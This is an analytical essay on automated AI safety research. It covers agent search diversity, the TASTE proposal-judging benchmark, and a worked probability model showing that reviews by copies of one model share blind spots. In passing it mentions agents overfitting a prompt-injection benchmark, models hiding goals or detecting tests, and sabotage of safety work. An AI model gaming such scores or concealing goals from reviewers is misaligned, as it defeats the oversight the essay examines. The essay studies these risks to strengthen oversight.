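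The searches reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive one, but the timing is weak evidence that variety caused the gains, because most searches find the easy improvements first. The first quarter was also only slightly more varied than the rest, and the breadth of a team's ideas didn't correlate with its performance. Agents may converge because they have found something that works. On jailbreaks and one other failure, the agents changed their main training method midway, when another one performed better.

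In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but let an agent test a method only if a model judge rated it sufficiently surprising given the literature. The resulting methods matched or beat those from the ordinary search on the agents' own benchmarks. The researchers then tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, while the surprising method for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary one and barely improved on the untrained model. The ordinary search had therefore missed a better method for power seeking, at least by Petri's measure. Because the experiment covered only two behaviors and the results were opposite, it can't show whether requiring novelty helps on average.

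### Human ideas as competition and as starting points

If narrow search severely limits the agents on these problems, experienced researchers should be able to suggest something the agents miss. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in technical AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

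The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. But the human ideas didn't help as starting points either. In 30 runs, agents implemented a human idea and then tried to improve on it. They did about as well as agents in 30 runs that chose their own direction.

The researchers also tested whether a mixture of human ideas would keep a team's search broad. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each. One had no human idea, one shared a single idea among its five agents, and one gave each agent a different idea. The teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with one. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and entropy was near 0.4 bits for all three in the second half of the run. The teams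 without human ideas had the highest average score at the end, though the difference was within the uncertainty.

This is evidence against the view that automated safety research lacks better human ideas, at least where progress can be scored. It is weaker evidence about unusual ideas, because the human ideas weren't especially unusual. On a scale from 1 to 100, model judges gave them novelty scores of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods without the novelty filter. The agents and the researchers had learned from the same literature.

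The jailbreak result also seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting points kept the agents from converging. In the August study, agents could abandon their starting idea once another mechanism clearly did better, and the leaderboard showed them which methods were ahead. But the April agents shared findings too, so this is only part of an explanation. The April directions were vague, which may have left each agent more room to find something good within its own area. Repeating the April comparison with several teams per condition would help settle the question.

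### Judging proposals without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which AI safety research is worth doing. Its benchmark contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

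To obtain the answers, Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The human figure of 77% is how often other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, scored the same proposal higher.

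Fable 5's score of 60% was only narrowly above chance, since guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance of at least one reaching 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. The nine tested models released after Fable 5 all scored lower, between 46% and 59%.

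Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer relative to the safety literature. The experts tended to favor the proposals that the models rated as newer, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. The models' own preferences had almost no consistent relation to these ratings, with correlations of −0.22 to 0.12. The models could evidently recognize novelty, which the experts valued, but gave it little weight when choosing. A filter that ignores novelty isn't biased against unusual proposals, but it will remove many that experts would have kept for their novelty.

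The models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it. On the 18 pairs where both proposals responded to the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it saw the question and 47% when it didn't. A proposal that challenges the question would presumably do badly with such a judge.

*TASTE* can't show what a model would leave out, because a model wrote the proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 80 proposals for each question and did most of the filtering before any expert saw the rest. A proposal that Opus 4.6 rarely writes or ranks low would be unlikely to reach the benchmark. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on the benchmark, no better than guessing, so its filtering may well have removed proposals that experts would have liked.

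A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. *TASTE* therefore measures agreement with fairly quick expert judgments, and nobody has checked which proposals would lead to good research.

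### Empirical and conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), divides alignment research by how people can check it. Empirical alignment research produces results that experiments or formal methods can test, whereas people have to judge conceptual research mainly by thinking through the arguments. For example, weak-to-strong supervision with a score is empirical, but it is a conceptual question whether success with a 4-billion-parameter student is evidence about supervising a system more capable than any person.

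Most real projects contain both work that can be scored and work that needs judgment. In one of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments, agents working on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes) saw scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. The researchers could detect this failure because they had other benchmarks. Deciding which benchmarks would be enough to justify releasing a model takes judgment, and an agent can't make that decision by optimizing the score.

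In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of judgment could make automated alignment research fail even if no agent sabotages it. They imagine a program in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The program's final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Producing this estimate requires at least two tasks that people can't reliably check.

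Automated safety research involves deciding what the available measurements show and combining the evidence. Developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. If ten studies all assume that a model can't tell when it is being tested, they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would. An assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if each study were correct on its own terms.

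Human research has both problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when agents do the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of an agent share weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same errors. Agents can also produce more research than people can compare, and eventually arguments that people can't follow.

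In many fields, later results correct such mistakes. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But an overly optimistic safety assessment may lead to the release of a dangerous model before later results reveal the error.

### An objection that every copy misses

Bowkis and colleagues discuss errors in general. Narrow search could produce one error in particular, which is the absence of a valid but unusual objection. The argument goes as follows:

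1. An agent drafts a safety argument, and copies of the same model look for objections. They mostly raise the objections that are familiar from their training.
2. Occasionally a copy raises an unusual objection that is valid. A judge built on the same model finds it unfamiliar too and may rank it below a more conventional concern.
3. Adding more copies repeats both steps with the same weights, so an objection that one copy misses will usually be missing from the others' reviews as well.
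4. The assessment reports that many reviewers found no serious flaw. A reader who treats the reviews as independent becomes far too confident.
5. If the objection concerns behavior that developers can't safely test, nothing corrects the mistake before release.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The April experiment and the work on other research agents support the first and third, and the fourth is a matter of arithmetic. Tang and Yang found that different models propose nearly the same ideas, so switching to another company's model may not help much. The second step is the least certain. *TASTE* found that judges mostly ignored novelty rather than penalizing it, and no study has measured how often models dismiss valid objections for being unfamiliar.

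Suppose that a safety argument has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Each reviewer misses a real flaw 30% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If m is the probability that every reviewer misses a real flaw, the chance that a flaw remains after all of them approve is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

If n independent reviewers each miss 30% of serious flaws, the fraction m that all of them miss is 0.3ⁿ. Suppose instead that the reviewers are copies of one model, that they share a blind spot containing 20% of serious flaws, and that each copy independently misses 12.5% of the rest. A single copy still misses 30% overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but m is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ.

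| Reviewers who approve | Chance of a flaw if they are independent | Chance of a flaw if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 4.8% |

Someone who assumed the reviews were independent would put the risk after five approvals at 0.06%, but it is almost 80 times as high. Reviews by copies after the second add almost nothing.

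Testing reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because a single reviewer is equally accurate in both columns. Developers would have to plant known flaws and count how often all the copies miss the same one. Even then, they could plant only flaws that someone had thought of. If the same model invented the flaws, it would probably leave out the kinds it misses as a reviewer.

A blind spot in real models is probably not absolute. If each copy raises the missing objection 1% of the time, the same rate as the valid route in the worked example, 256 reviews have a 92% chance of containing it at least once. A majority vote would discard it. Investigating every objection would find it, but would also mean checking the false ones. If each copy also raises a false objection 5% of the time, 256 reviews would contain about 13 false objections and two or three copies of the valid one. A person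 could read all of these in an afternoon. A judge with the same sense of what is familiar as the reviewers might sort them wrongly.

### Measurable work, weak ideas and human bias

One reply is that much safety work can be measured, so developers can automate it without depending on anyone's taste. Both Anthropic experiments support this, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried it close to the frontier. They had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the audit covers only failures researchers already know how to measure, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner point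 out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

A second reply is that most unusual ideas are bad, so a search that drops them loses little. *IdeaTaste* (2026) supports this for research proposals. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were more likely weak directions than opportunities researchers had missed. But the experts were predicting success and didn't run the experiments. Bao and colleagues found that scientists tend to prefer hypotheses resembling their own, which could lower the ratings of unmatched ideas.

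The reply is also weaker for objections than for proposals. Pursuing 50 unusual research projects may not be worth the effort if only one succeeds, but checking 50 unusual objections to a safety argument may be worthwhile even if only one is correct, because that one could stop the release of a dangerous model. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how quickly someone can refute a bad objection.

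The third reply is that human reviewers are biased too. They are certainly inconsistent. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, the main cause was one researcher misreading a proposal, and in 9% it was one not knowing about earlier work. Human researchers also share assumptions, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and the April agents succeeded in directions their own designers had expected to fail.

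People can be useful reviewers even if they are no better than models, however, as long as they make different mistakes. In the numerical example, five copies have approved an argument that still has a 4.8% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose a person who misses 60% of flaws, twice as many as a single copy, also reviews it and finds nothing. If that person's misses are independent of the model's, the risk falls to 2.9%, lower than any number of additional copies could bring it. The benefit shrinks if the person reads only the model's summary of the evidence, or learned what to worry about from the same papers as the model.
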